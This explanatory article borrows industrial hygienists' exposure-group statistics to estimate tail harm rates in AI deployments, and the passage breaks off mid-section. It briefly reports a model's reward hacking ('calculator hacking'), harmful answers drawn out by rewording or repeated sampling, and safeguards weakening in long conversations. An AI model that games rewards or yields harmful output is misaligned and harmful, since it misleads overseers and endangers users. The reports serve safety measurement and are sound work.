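# Estimating tail risk in AI deployment by sampling from groups of measured similarity

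## What is a tail harm rate, and why estimate it by group?

A tail harm rate is how often an AI system causes harm in the settings where harm is most frequent. Developers usually report an average instead, which is the share of all their test conversations that were harmful. The average works well when harm is spread evenly across a system's uses, but if a small share of uses produces most of the harm, it can be low even though some users get harmful answers fifty times as often as others.

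Measuring every use at length would cost too much. Industrial hygienists, who assess workers' exposure to hazards they breathe in or touch, have long worked under the same constraint. A practitioner in AIHA's *Filling the Gaps* (2024), an article from the American hygienists' association, says that nobody can measure people one at a time, so they have to be grouped. Hygienists then measure a few workers in each group and use the results to estimate the exposure of the rest. Applied to AI, the procedure would sort prompts, users or customers into groups by measured data, sample some of each group, and estimate the harm rate near the group's upper end. Researchers have studied many parts of this procedure on language models, but no published study appears to have carried out the whole procedure on an AI system.

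### The basic terms

A *member* is one unit of a group: a prompt, a user or a deployment. A *deployment*, in the narrow sense that grouping needs, is one setting in which people use an AI system, such as one customer's integration with its own instructions, tools and users. (The word also commonly means the release of a model to everyone.)

A member's *harm rate* is the probability that one response or conversation from that member meets a fixed definition of harm. The rate depends on which unit is used. If a conversation has ten responses and one is harmful, the rate is 10% by response and 100% by conversation. Santoro (2026) discusses the same choice for hospitals in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, where one set of harms gives different rates per model output, per AI-assisted clinical decision and per patient encounter.

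The definition of harm has to stay fixed as well, along with the *grader*, the person or model that applies it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) froze a grader prompt for each kind of misbehaviour before release and ran the same prompts on real traffic afterwards. One behaviour they tracked was "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns credit in training. Their grader found it in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, or about 0.035%. Rates of that size are typical of the problem. They are far too low to notice in a few hundred tests but still mean a large number of events in a popular product.

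An *exposure group* is a set of members whose harm rates are similar enough that measuring some of them gives information about the rest. The idea adapts the hygienists' similar exposure group, which *The Importance of SEG Development* (Arnold and Sahmel, 2024) describes as having a single exposure distribution. Harm rates still vary within even a well-formed group, and the *upper-tail harm rate* is the rate that only a small share of its members exceed. The usual choice is the 95th percentile across members, which is the lowest harm rate that at least 95% of them do not exceed, though the mathematics does not require this particular percentile.

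### An invented example: 400 deployments

Suppose that a company sells access to one model and has 400 customers who use it under the label "customer service". The numbers here are invented. Each deployment handles the same number of conversations. In 360 of them the harm rate is 0.01%, one conversation in 10,000. In the other 40 it is 0.5%, one in 200. The mean harm rate is

(360 × 0.01% + 40 × 0.5%) / 400 = 0.059%.

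Suppose every deployment handles 10,000 conversations. The 360 deployments produce one harmful conversation each, for a total of 360, and the 40 produce 50 each, for a total of 2,000. A tenth of the deployments therefore account for about 85% of the 2,360 harmful conversations. The mean rate of 0.059% is about six times the rate for the 360 deployments and less than an eighth of the rate for the 40.

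The label "customer service" doesn't identify the 40 with the higher harm rate. It names a business purpose, but something else may raise the harm rate, such as a tool that issues refunds without a check, an instruction never to turn a customer away, or a clientele in financial distress. A reviewer who sorts by label puts all 400 in one group, samples a handful, and most likely draws only from the other 360.

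Labels can differ widely from measured harm. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports results for 6,000 prompts and seven models. About 53% of the prompts were labeled "malicious", but only 509 (8.5%) made at least one model fail. Of those 509, 159 made exactly one model fail and 18 made all seven fail. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models failed and no other model did. A harm rate therefore depends on both the member and the model, and a group sorted for one model may need sorting again for the next. The study recorded only whether a model failed on a prompt, which is coarser than a rate, but the gap between 53% and 8.5% is too wide for that to matter much.

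A prompt's topic, like its intent, is an unreliable guide to its probability of getting a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 309 harmful queries in 25 ways, keeping the meaning and adding no tricks. They then estimated the probability that each version would get a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million. For the worst of that question's 25 rewrites, it was 19%. Sorting the prompts by topic would have put these two in the same group.

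The example assumes equal traffic to keep the arithmetic simple, but real customers' traffic varies. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar point about categories of content: a 1% failure rate produces far fewer failures in a rare category than in a common one. If the 40 deployments in the example handled 1,000 conversations each while the others kept their 10,000, they would produce 200 of 560 harmful conversations, about 36%, and the mean over all conversations would fall to 0.015%. The 95th percentile across deployments would stay at 0.5%, because each deployment counts equally regardless of traffic. Evaluators need to weight by traffic to estimate total harm, but not to find out how badly some customers fare.

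### Two sources of chance

When someone tests a few of the 400 deployments, the result depends on chance, both in which deployments they pick and in what the model produces for each one.

Suppose an evaluator picks one deployment at random and reads 100 of its conversations. The chance of picking one of the 40 is one in ten. Even then, at a harm rate of 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that all 100 conversations are harmless and the evaluator misses the higher risk. A sample can also overstate the harm rate. About one time in a hundred, 100 conversations from one of the 360 will include a harmful one, which gives an observed rate of 1%, a hundred times the true rate.

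Hygienists separate the same two kinds of variability. Arnold and Sahmel describe between-worker variability as the difference in mean exposure from one worker to another, which comes from their tasks and work habits. Within-worker variability is the variation in repeated measurements of one worker, and it comes from changes in the workplace. The remedy for a high reading is to change how some workers do the job if the workers differ greatly, or to change their shared environment if each worker's readings vary around a common level. The counterparts for AI are *between-member variance* and *within-member variance*. By analogy, large differences between deployments are a reason to add safeguards to particular ones, and small differences are a reason to change the model.

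When the group member is a prompt, the chance variation within it comes from the model's own sampling. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and usually draws from them, so the same prompt can yield a refusal one time and harmful instructions the next. To measure how much harm is missed by checking a single answer, Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful queries to five small open models, without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each query, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer. Those percentages should not be applied to today's largest systems, but the mechanism applies to any model that samples its output. When the group member is a deployment or a user, chance also affects which prompts arrive.

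Methods differ in which chance they keep:

- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, switch off the model's sampling, so that each prompt has one fixed response and all the chance lies in the draw of the prompt.
- Williams and colleagues draw a large number of real conversations and generate one new response to each. That mixes both chances and gives a good overall rate, with almost no information on any single conversation's rate.
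- Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, keep the two apart. They define a query's elicitation probability, which is the harm rate of a prompt under another name, and then study how it varies over queries.

Jones and colleagues write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that the top 1/n of queries reach:

P[ p(x) ≥ Q(n) ] = 1/n,

where x is a query drawn at random and p(x) its elicitation probability. With n = 20 this is the top 5%, so Q(20) is the 95th percentile across prompts. They look at the upper end because much of the risk in a large release frequently comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

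### Mean, confidence bound and percentile

People now use "worst plausible harm rate" for three different numbers and often confuse them. Telling them apart requires some vocabulary from survey statistics.

The *population* is everything the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about, such as the 400 deployments or all of their conversations. A *sample* is the part the evaluator examines. It is a *probability sample* if every member of the population had a known, non-zero chance of selection. Statistics Canada's *Probability sampling* explains that such a sample is worth the effort and expense because the known chances let a statistician draw inferences from the sample to the population. User complaints are not a probability sample, since no one knows how likely a harmed user is to complain. A *stratum* is a part of the population that the evaluator defines beforehand and samples separately.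 An exposure group can serve as a stratum, but so can a region or a price plan, even if no one claims that its members are alike in harm.

NIST's *What are confidence intervals?* defines a confidence interval as a range of values likely to contain the population figure of interest. ASTM stresses that the "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes the method's long-run performance. If evaluators repeated the same sampling many times under identical conditions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. An upper confidence bound is the one-sided version.

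Suppose an evaluator draws 100,000 conversations at random from all of the invented company's traffic and finds 59 harmful ones, exactly the expected number. The three quantities are then as follows.

| Quantity | Question that it answers | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm rate | What share of all conversations is harmful? | 0.059% |
| Upper 95% confidence bound on the mean | How high might the mean be, given this sample? | 0.073% |
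| 95th percentile across deployments | What rate do at most 5% of deployments exceed? | 0.5% |

The bound of 0.073% applies to the average harm rate across deployments. It does not mean that 95% of deployments are below 0.073%. In fact 90% are, and the other 10% have a rate nearly seven times that. More data reduces uncertainty about the average, so the bound moves closer to it. With a million conversations, 590 of them harmful, the bound falls to 0.063%. The 95th percentile stays where it was, because it reflects a real difference between customers that more sampling will not remove.

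An evaluator with only a small sample is also uncertain about the percentile, and can put a confidence bound on it. ITRC's *Appendix A. Upper Limits Used to Estimate Background Threshold Values*, a guide for soil surveys, calls this bound an upper tolerance limit.

A percentile can also miss a tail that is smaller than the share of deployments above that percentile. If only 16 of the 400 deployments had the high rate, they would make up 4% of the set, and the 95th percentile would be 0.01%, the rate for ordinary deployments. One remedy is to average over the worst 5%. Here, that would mean 16 bad deployments and four ordinary ones, with an average of about 0.4%. *SHARP* (2026) applies this kind of statistic to prompts. It gives Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long superseded, nearly equal mean risk scores of 0.46 and 0.45. Over the worst 5% of prompts, the scores are 3.50 and 3.78,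 so Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the slightly better average but the worse tail. The difference is modest, and the scores are not harm rates because they combine several kinds of social harm. Still, they show that an average can rank two models in the wrong order for someone who cares about the tail.

Another approach is to fix the rate and measure what fraction of members exceed it, which Jones and colleagues call the behaviour frequency. At a threshold of 0.1%, it is 10% for the 400 deployments, and it would be 4% if only 16 were bad. They distinguish it from aggregate risk, the probability of at least one harmful output when every query gets a single response. For one conversation from each of the 400 deployments, the aggregate risk would be about 21%, even though each conversation is very likely to be harmless.

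### What a group estimate can inform

If the company halved the harm rate in all of the 360 better deployments, it would prevent 180 of the 2,360 harmful conversations. If it brought the harm rate in the 40 worst deployments down to that of the rest, it would prevent 1,960, while changing things for only a tenth of its customers. This is why it makes sense to look at the tail before deciding where safeguards go. The same reasoning applies to monitoring, since reviewers would find 50 times as many harmful conversations in an hour spent on the 40 as in an hour spent on the others.

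The company can learn from a 95th percentile of 0.5% that such deployments exist, but not which ones they are. A random sample of 60 deployments would contain about six of the 40, leaving 34 unidentified. The grouping matters as much as the estimate because, to find the other 34, the company would have to work out what the six have in common, perhaps a particular tool or type of user, and sort the 400 again by that feature.

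Estimates can also inform the decision to release a model, a use that Williams and colleagues foresee for theirs. The decision can depend on which number the release rule uses. With a limit of 0.1%, the invented company passes on its mean and on the confidence bound, but fails on the 95th percentile. Williams and colleagues still consider deliberate stress tests crucial for tail risks and do not offer their method as a replacement. A sample of ordinary use cannot show harms that occur only under other conditions.

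None of these figures measures how bad the harm is. A rate counts events, so if the definition covers both a rude reply and instructions for making a poison, each adds one to the count. Pooling different types of harm can also hide large differences between them. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared six types of harm in AI assistants that take audio input and found that rates of privacy and psychological harm tended to be above a model's overall unsafe rate, while rates of physical and financial harm were mostly below it. Muse Spark 1.2 had a substantially lower overall rate but was still disproportionately weak on psychological harm.

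Eshra and colleagues give each response a severity score r and estimate the probability that r reaches a threshold τ. In their experiments the score measures wasted computation, such as the length of a runaway answer, but the same approach can use other scores. Each τ defines a different event, and raising τ step by step shows how fast the probability falls as the behaviour gets worse. It would be harder to agree on scores for harm to people. A workable substitute is to define each level of severity separately and estimate a rate for each.

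The groups may also change depending on which harm is measured. The 40 deployments might have the highest rates of bad financial advice but be no worse than the rest on self-harm. Occupational hygienists face the same problem with each hazard they measure, since two welders can breathe the same fumes but work at very different distances from the noise.

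## Why did industrial hygiene move from job titles to measured exposure?

Industrial hygienists once assumed that workers who did the same job in the same factory had about the same exposure. When researchers measured these workers repeatedly, they found that exposure varied far more than that within most groups. Hygienists then began grouping workers by measured exposure, which is a close precedent for sorting AI deployments by data instead of by labels such as "customer service".

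In a 1977 manual, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) advised hygienists to check a workplace by measuring the few employees they believed were most exposed. *Variability in Workplace Exposures and the Design of Efficient Measurement* (Burdorf and van Tongeren, 2003) reports that hygienists could not reliably identify those employees in advance. Hygienists turned to measuring a sample of workers with similar exposures, which required them to decide which workers were similar.

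In 1979, Corn and Esmen proposed grouping workers into "exposure zones". According to Arnold and Sahmel, workers belonged in the same zone if they did similar tasks, handled similar hazardous agents, and worked in similar surroundings, including ventilation. A hygienist could assess all three criteria by studying the plant, before taking any measurements. Two welders who joined the same steel under the same extractor hood would share a zone, and a reading from one would be used for both.

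Observation alone can't confirm that workers with the same job title have the same exposure. Of two welders, one may lean over the seam while the other keeps his head out of the smoke. A single reading from each isn't enough either, because one of them may have been measured on an unusually smoky day. A hygienist has to measure the same people more than once to tell whether a worker's exposure is usually high or was only high that day.

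### Separating workers from days

In their analysis of such repeated measurements, Kromhout, Symanski and Rappaport (1993), in *A comprehensive evaluation of within- and between-worker components of occupational exposure*, used a model with one term for each source of variation. For worker i on day j,

ln(exposure) = μ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the group's mean log exposure, bᵢ is the difference between worker i's average log exposure and the group's, and eᵢⱼ is the difference between worker i's log exposure on day j and that worker's average. The model uses logarithms because exposures tend to differ by multiples, and logarithms turn multiples into sums. It assumes that bᵢ and eᵢⱼ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations σ_B and σ_W. The between-member variance is σ_B², and the within-member variance is σ_W².

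The size of σ_B shows how alike the workers are. The middle 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so the middle 95% of workers have log averages between μ − 1.96σ_B and μ + 1.96σ_B. Those two ends are 3.92σ_B apart. A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the worker at the top of this range has

R = exp(3.92 × σ_B)

times the average exposure of the worker at the bottom. The group mean μ has dropped out, which lets hygienists compare groups exposed to different substances at very different levels. For a two-fold range, σ_B has to be ln 2 / 3.92 = 0.693 / 3.92, or about 0.18. A ten-fold range corresponds to 0.59 and a 50-fold range to 1.0.

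Researchers estimate σ_B by analysis of variance. The spread of the workers' measured averages would overstate σ_B, because random day-to-day variation adds σ_W²/n to the variance of those averages when each worker has n readings. The analysis estimates σ_W² from the differences among each worker's own readings, then subtracts σ_W²/n. Suppose that each worker has two readings, that the workers' averages have a variance of 0.37, and that readings from one worker have a variance of 0.48. Subtracting half of 0.48, or 0.24, from 0.37 leaves 0.13 for real differences between workers, which makes σ_B about 0.36 and R about four.

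### How mixed the groups were

Rappaport set a strict standard in a 1991 review. He called a group *monomorphic* if 95% of its workers' mean exposures lay within a factor of two (R ≤ 2). Of the 31 groups he examined, 27 did not meet this standard. Burdorf and van Tongeren give the ranges for those groups as 2.6-fold to 6,230-fold. Kromhout and two colleagues then wrote to the journal proposing a better way to calculate the variances, and the correspondence led to a joint project with far more data.

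The resulting database held almost 20,000 measurements of chemical exposure. Kromhout and colleagues grouped workers by job title and factory, and required at least five workers in each group and at least two measurements of each worker. After they removed groups and measurements that did not meet their criteria, 165 groups remained, with 1,574 workers and 13,945 measurements.

Only 42 of the 165 groups (25%) had 95% of their workers' mean exposures within a two-fold range. The range was more than ten-fold in almost 30% of the groups and more than 50-fold in 10%. At the median σ_B, the range R is about four-fold. Individual workers' exposures varied even more from day to day, and the same calculation with the median σ_W gives a range of about 15-fold, so a survey that took one reading per worker could easily miss the differences between workers.

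Arnold and Sahmel report this result differently, as 183 groups, roughly 80% of which had workers who were not similarly exposed. The paper they cite has 165 groups, about 75% of which missed the two-fold criterion. The number 183 matches the total in one part of that paper, a comparison of 116 groups of randomly chosen workers with 67 groups of workers chosen in other ways. The extra 18 may be groups that the researchers later dropped. The 80% probably comes from a companion paper, *Variation of exposure between workers in homogeneous exposure groups*, in which the same three researchers, Rappaport, Kromhout and Symanski (1993), found only about 20% of groups uniformly exposed. The conclusion is much the same with either figure.

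The 25% figure may not hold elsewhere, because the database was not a random sample of workplaces. Dutch groups made up 87% of the original 522, and about three quarters of the measurements came from the chemical industry. But within a year, other researchers confirmed the general finding among bakers, electric power workers and sodium borate workers.

Kromhout and colleagues looked for visible features of a workplace that would show which groups were mixed. Such features might have let hygienists keep grouping workers by job title. Whether people worked indoors or outdoors and whether the process ran continuously or intermittently together explained 41% of the variation among groups in day-to-day variance. Only the type of process helped explain the variation in between-worker variance, and it accounted for 13%, with a poor fit. The researchers concluded that nobody could tell in advance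 which job-and-factory groups were homogeneous. Differences between workers probably came from work style and the mix of tasks, which job titles don't record.

Skin exposure fits that explanation. In 23 groups of rubber workers, the median between-worker spread in skin exposure implies a roughly nine-fold range, wider than for gases and vapours. Kromhout and colleagues suggest that personal behaviour matters more for skin exposure than for airborne exposure, but they urge caution because all 23 groups came from one industry.

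How hygienists chose which workers to measure also affected the result. Exposure varied more between workers in groups chosen at random, with a median range of about six-fold, compared with about three-fold in the other groups. Convenience samples can therefore make a group look more uniform than it is.

### Grouping after measurement

If nobody can tell in advance which workers have similar exposures, hygienists can measure first and group afterwards. Rappaport proposed sampling the whole workforce at random and then dividing it into monomorphic groups. Arnold and Sahmel call this the sampling approach, in contrast to Corn and Esmen's observational approach.

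In their slides, Arnold and Sahmel seem to treat Rappaport's limit of 2 as a geometric standard deviation, exp(σ), which would be a much weaker test. A between-worker geometric standard deviation of 2 lets workers' means span about a 15-fold range. Keeping the means within a two-fold range requires a value below about 1.2. Arnold and Sahmel also mention a limit of 4, which they attribute to AIHA and the British safety regulator. Applied to workers' means, that limit would allow a range of about 230-fold, so it presumably refers to all of a group's readings taken together.

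Hygienists had good reasons to keep grouping workers before measuring them. They usually have money for only a few measurements, and each takes most of a shift. Measuring first also doesn't settle how to group the workers who were not measured. A new employee has no readings, so a hygienist can assign him to a group only by something visible, such as his tasks or machine.

The variance estimates are also unstable in small groups, and some of the results Kromhout and colleagues list are hard to believe. For five workers in a brass foundry, with 15 measurements of zinc dust, the estimated between-worker variance was zero, which would mean all five had the same average exposure. For five workers in an animal-feed plant, with 12 measurements of dust, the estimated range was 28,577-fold. The zeros arise because the analysis subtracts the part of the spread due to chance from the whole observed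 spread. When exposure varies a lot from day to day, the part due to chance can be the larger of the two, and the analysis then sets the difference to zero.

This could have undermined the main finding, since noise can make groups look more uniform or more mixed than they are. But Kromhout and colleagues found that the ranges between workers were distributed in nearly the same way in groups of five to seven workers as in larger groups, and in groups with up to 25 measurements as in those with more. If noise had produced most of the spread, the better-measured groups should have looked different. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than the estimate for any one group.

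*An exposure-assessments strategy accounting for within- and between-worker sources of variability* (Rappaport, Lyles and Kupper, 1995) proposed a compromise in which the hygienist starts with an existing occupational group and tests it. The hygienist measures ten randomly chosen workers for two full shifts each and estimates the variances within and between workers. If the group isn't monomorphic, the hygienist tries another way of grouping. If exposures are unacceptable, the hygienist uses the same variances to help choose between changing the shared workplace and changing particular people's work.

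A hygienist can realistically take twenty measurements, but they are a weak test of whether a group's workers have similar exposures. In a group with the median variances from the 1993 database, the workers' true mean exposures span about a four-fold range. If the hygienist measured ten of these workers twice each, the estimated between-worker variance would be zero about 27% of the time. The group would then look perfectly uniform, and the hygienist would have no reason to regroup the workers.

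Cheaper instruments can help define exposure groups. Mino and Quémerais (2017), in *Using a Particle Counter to Inform the Creation of Similar Exposure Groups*, studied a steel fabrication shop with about 250 employees. They drew up preliminary groups from job descriptions, interviews and purchasing records. Then they held a particle counter near workers' faces for five seconds at a time during each task, and weighted the readings by the share of the shift that each job spent on the task. Helpers and fitters were about as exposed as welders, the obvious group to worry about, because they spent more time grinding and drilling. Because the study estimated exposure by job and took no repeated full-shift readings of individuals, it could correct the boundaries between groups but couldn't show how much people within a group differed.

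Current practice still combines judgement with measurement. *Review of human health exposure assessment frameworks in the United States* (Nembhard, Boles and colleagues, 2026) covers 99 approaches to exposure assessment. It describes AIHA's strategy as a cycle in which hygienists characterise the workplace, judge whether exposures are acceptable, collect more information where needed, and reassess on a schedule. The frameworks disagree on whether to define a similar exposure group, which Nembhard and colleagues say can confuse practitioners.

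### Asphalt and mineral dust

Recent measurements show that job titles can still hide large differences in exposure. For *Characterization of occupational exposure to air pollutants during asphalt milling and paving* (2025), Hedmer, Lovén and colleagues studied eight millers, who strip old asphalt from roads, and 18 pavers, who lay the new surface. They measured each person's exposure up to three times for two pollutants: nitrogen dioxide, which comes from diesel exhaust, and polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons (PAHs), some of which cause cancer. The last column below gives R, calculated from the paper's variances.

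| Group and pollutant | Between-worker variance | Between-worker share of total variance | Range of workers' means (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millers, PAHs | 0.425 | 63.4% | 13-fold |
| Millers, nitrogen dioxide | 1.767 | 96.3% | 183-fold |
| Pavers, PAHs | 1.032 | 74.8% | 54-fold |
| Pavers, nitrogen dioxide | 0.104 | 28.6% | 3.5-fold |

None of the four meets the two-fold standard. The pavers come close for nitrogen dioxide but are far from it for PAHs, so the same 18 people form a fairly good group for one hazard and a poor one for the other. Hedmer and colleagues attribute the differences between workers to their different tasks. For example, "miller" covered both the operator of the milling machine and the driver of the sweeper that followed it. The highest nitrogen dioxide reading, 550 micrograms per cubic metre, came from a sweeper driver on a quiet road, which suggested that his own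 machine was the source.

An evaluator should report the between-worker variance as well as its share of the total, because workers can have similar exposures even when the share is high. A group with a between-worker variance of 0.03 and a within-worker variance of 0.01 would have a between-worker share of 75%, about the same as the pavers' share for PAHs, yet its workers' means would lie within a factor of two. The 183-fold figure also needs care, because it extends a normal curve beyond what data from eight people can support. Across the measured shifts, the millers' nitrogen dioxide readings ran from 21 to 550, a 26-fold range.

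Poorly chosen groups can make individual exposure records inaccurate, as the Australian mineral-sands industry shows. Its workers breathe dust containing radioactive thorium, and companies record each worker's intake from measurements of his group. *NORM dust intake* (Hewson, Ralph and Cattani, 2026) re-examined one company's readings for 47 "dry-plant operators" in 2005 and 2006. The group's mean was 350 millibecquerels per cubic metre. Three operators had at least 24 readings each, enough for a comparison, and two of them differed significantly from the group. One averaged 510, 46% above the group's mean. The other averaged 220, so the group's mean overstated his exposure by 59%.

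Regulatory guidance made the first man's record worse by calling for the group's geometric mean. That was only 230, so his recorded dose would have been less than half of what his own readings implied. Three operators out of 47 are too few to show how common such errors were, and Hewson and colleagues advise caution about the comparison, which required about 25 readings per person. The Western Australian industry now takes 0.27 samples per worker per year, down from 1.4 in 1993, so most workers' records depend entirely on the group they are in.

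### What carries over to AI

Occupational health researchers have begun to apply their methods to AI, though for a different purpose. In *You vs. the Robot Factory* (2025), Sadowski, a scientist working under a NIOSH contract, calls for a science of "algorithmic hygiene" that would connect features of AI systems to workers' health. His examples include a self-driving forklift and a ventilation system run by a trained algorithm. The framework does not represent NIOSH's official position.

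Sadowski sets out five principles. He prefers the term "trained algorithm" to "artificial intelligence", and he separates the algorithm from the machine that carries it. He argues that software cannot create a chemical or physical hazard by itself, though it can change the risk from one and can directly cause stress. Safety professionals can use familiar "hazard-side" methods, such as incident reports and air measurements, without knowing how the software works, but "system-side" questions about its data and design improve the assessment. He also distinguishes controls that the customer can apply from those that only the developer can.

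Two of these ideas are useful for grouping deployments. An evaluator can measure harm in each deployment from the outside, as a hygienist measures dust. The evaluator can also sort deployments by features drawn from the system-side questions, such as whether conditions match those in the training data. Sadowski's example is a ventilation algorithm trained in dry California that malfunctions in humid Florida. But the framework has no procedure for forming groups or estimating variance, and Sadowski reports no test of it. He based it on an informal literature review and conversations with colleagues. He describes this research on AI as "in its infancy" in a conference abstract on the same framework, APHA's *You vs. the robot factory* (2025).

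The statistical model needs some changes before anyone can use it on harm rates. An exposure is a dose, a quantity that one shift's sample can measure fairly well. A harm rate is the frequency of an outcome, and one conversation yields only a yes or a no. Most samples from most deployments would contain no harm, and zero has no logarithm. A natural adaptation keeps the member effect but moves it inside a probability:

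ln[ pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) ] = μ + bᵢ,

where pᵢ is the harm rate of deployment i, and the number of harmful conversations in a sample of n follows a binomial distribution with that rate. When rates are low, 1 − pᵢ is almost 1, so exp(3.92 × σ_B) still approximates the ratio between the deployments at the two ends of the middle 95%.

Precision is much harder to achieve, however. The measurement uncertainty of a mineral-dust reading averaged 14%. To estimate a harm rate that precisely, an evaluator needs to find about 51 harmful conversations, because the relative error of a count is roughly one over its square root. For the invented company's 40 worst deployments, which have a harm rate of 0.5%, the evaluator would have to read about 10,000 conversations from each, which is all of their traffic. For the 360 others, the evaluator would have to read about 510,000 each.

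The normal curve may also be the wrong shape. The invented company's deployments form two clusters, one at 0.01% and one at 0.5%. A normal curve with the same mean and variance on the log scale would put the 95th percentile at 0.10%, a fifth of the true value. A single missing safeguard could split real deployments this way, so an evaluator should plot the measured rates before trusting the formula.

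AI evaluators can estimate within-member variance more easily than hygienists can when the member is a prompt, because they can give a model the same prompt thousands of times. This weakens the old argument from cost. Repeated prompting helps less when the member is a deployment or a user, because evaluators have to collect those conversations from real use or imitate them.

AI deployments also differ from dust because users can react to safety measures. If the company adds a filter to its 40 worst deployments, users who want harmful answers may reword their requests or move to one of the other 360. Angell and colleagues showed that rewording alone can raise the chance of a harmful answer. Adding the filter can therefore change the groups themselves.

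Models change faster than most factories. Dust levels at the Australian plant stayed fairly stable over five years, and the approved way of measuring them has hardly changed since the late 1980s, so an old reading could still be informative. A company that replaces its model changes the conditions in all 400 deployments at once. Some features that distinguished the worst 40, such as a refund tool with no check on it, may still matter, but others may have depended on a weakness of the old model. The company would have to measure some deployments from each group again to find out which features still matter.

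## How can prompts, users and deployments be grouped by measured similarity?

An evaluator can form exposure groups by measuring the harm rates of a few randomly chosen members, looking for visible features associated with high rates, and using those features to sort the rest. Hygienists do something similar when they group workers by job title and then test the grouping. For AI systems, the procedure is still a proposal. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a member, because the same harmful events can give a low rate per conversation and a much higher rate per user.

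### Choosing the unit

Suppose that each of a user's n conversations has the same probability p of harm, and that one conversation has no effect on the next. The probability that the user has at least one harmful conversation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a harm occurs in p = 0.1% of conversations, 9.5% of users will have encountered it after n = 100 conversations each.

The formula overstates the share of users affected if some users have much higher rates than others. Suppose the average is still 0.1%, but all the harmful conversations involve 5% of users, who have a rate of 2%. After 100 conversations each, about 87% of those users have had a harmful one, which is 4.3% of all users. Fewer users are affected than if everyone had the same rate, but the high-rate users average two harmful conversations each. An evaluator who knows only the average rate per conversation can't distinguish the two cases.

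Few developers publish figures for both units. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the clearest ones, which measure signs of distress in users rather than failures by the model.

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

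OpenAI says these are initial estimates that may change materially. The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the one for messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

Comparing the share of messages that show signs of psychosis with the share of users who do can help show whether the signs are concentrated in particular people. If the average user sent 20 messages a week and the signs were spread randomly across messages, about 0.2% of users would show them, nearly three times the reported 0.07%. To match the reported figure, the signs would have to be concentrated in fewer people, at about three messages each. But 20 is only an assumption, and at seven messages a week the two reported rates are consistent with no concentration. A developer who publishes both rates should therefore also publish the average number of messages per user.

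The formula is also weaker when the trials are turns in one conversation, because the harm rate may rise as the conversation goes on. In a post about people in crisis, OpenAI says its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, then respond badly after many more messages. OpenAI has since estimated that its models were over 95% reliable in a set of long conversations chosen for their difficulty, but even a small decline in reliability would make the harm rate in early turns a poor estimate of the rate in later ones.

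Some harms build up over weeks, so a grader who reads one conversation at a time could miss them. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) cites reports of two suicides that followed weeks or months of intensive use of companion chatbots, though it does not claim that these cases prove that harm builds up this way. OpenAI says of its own detection work that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations.

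Privacy restrictions can prevent researchers from grouping conversations by user even when that is the right grouping. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to individual transcripts, so they could not tell whether those conversations came from many users or from a few who returned every day.

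A sensible default is to group by the unit that somebody can act on. The invented company can change one customer's tools or instructions, so it should group deployments. A developer deciding what to train a model to refuse would learn more from groups of prompts.

### Similar text and similar harm rates

The easiest way to group prompts is by their text. A program can turn each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with related meanings, and then cluster the prompts by their embeddings without measuring any harm. These clusters can serve as exposure groups only if prompts with similar meanings also have similar harm rates.

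The rewriting experiment by Angell and colleagues, the source of the earlier xenophobia example, tests that condition most directly. Another of its queries asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. Using importance sampling, a method for estimating the probability of rare events, the researchers put Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer at about one in seven million. For the worst of the 25 rewrites, which asked for "strategies" and replaced "because of" with "on account of", the estimate was about one in 700, or 10,000 times higher.

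The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be high partly by chance, so Angell and colleagues checked it with new answers. They took 100 of the queries and sampled 100 answers to each version.

| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, original wording | Queries with a harmful answer, worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The differences are therefore real, but the experiment compares an original wording with the most extreme of 25 alternatives, which is a harsher test than comparing two typical wordings. A few of the rewrites also changed the request. One dropped the user's admission of wanting to "trick" a shop into a refund and asked only how to proceed legally. The worst wording also varied by model. For the gender question, it was different for each of the three models listed.

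A prompt's text can still carry some information about its harm rate. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested whether text could help find prompts that look safe in a short test but fail in a longer one. They gave 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench to two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They collected five responses per prompt in a first run and 150 in a separate second run.

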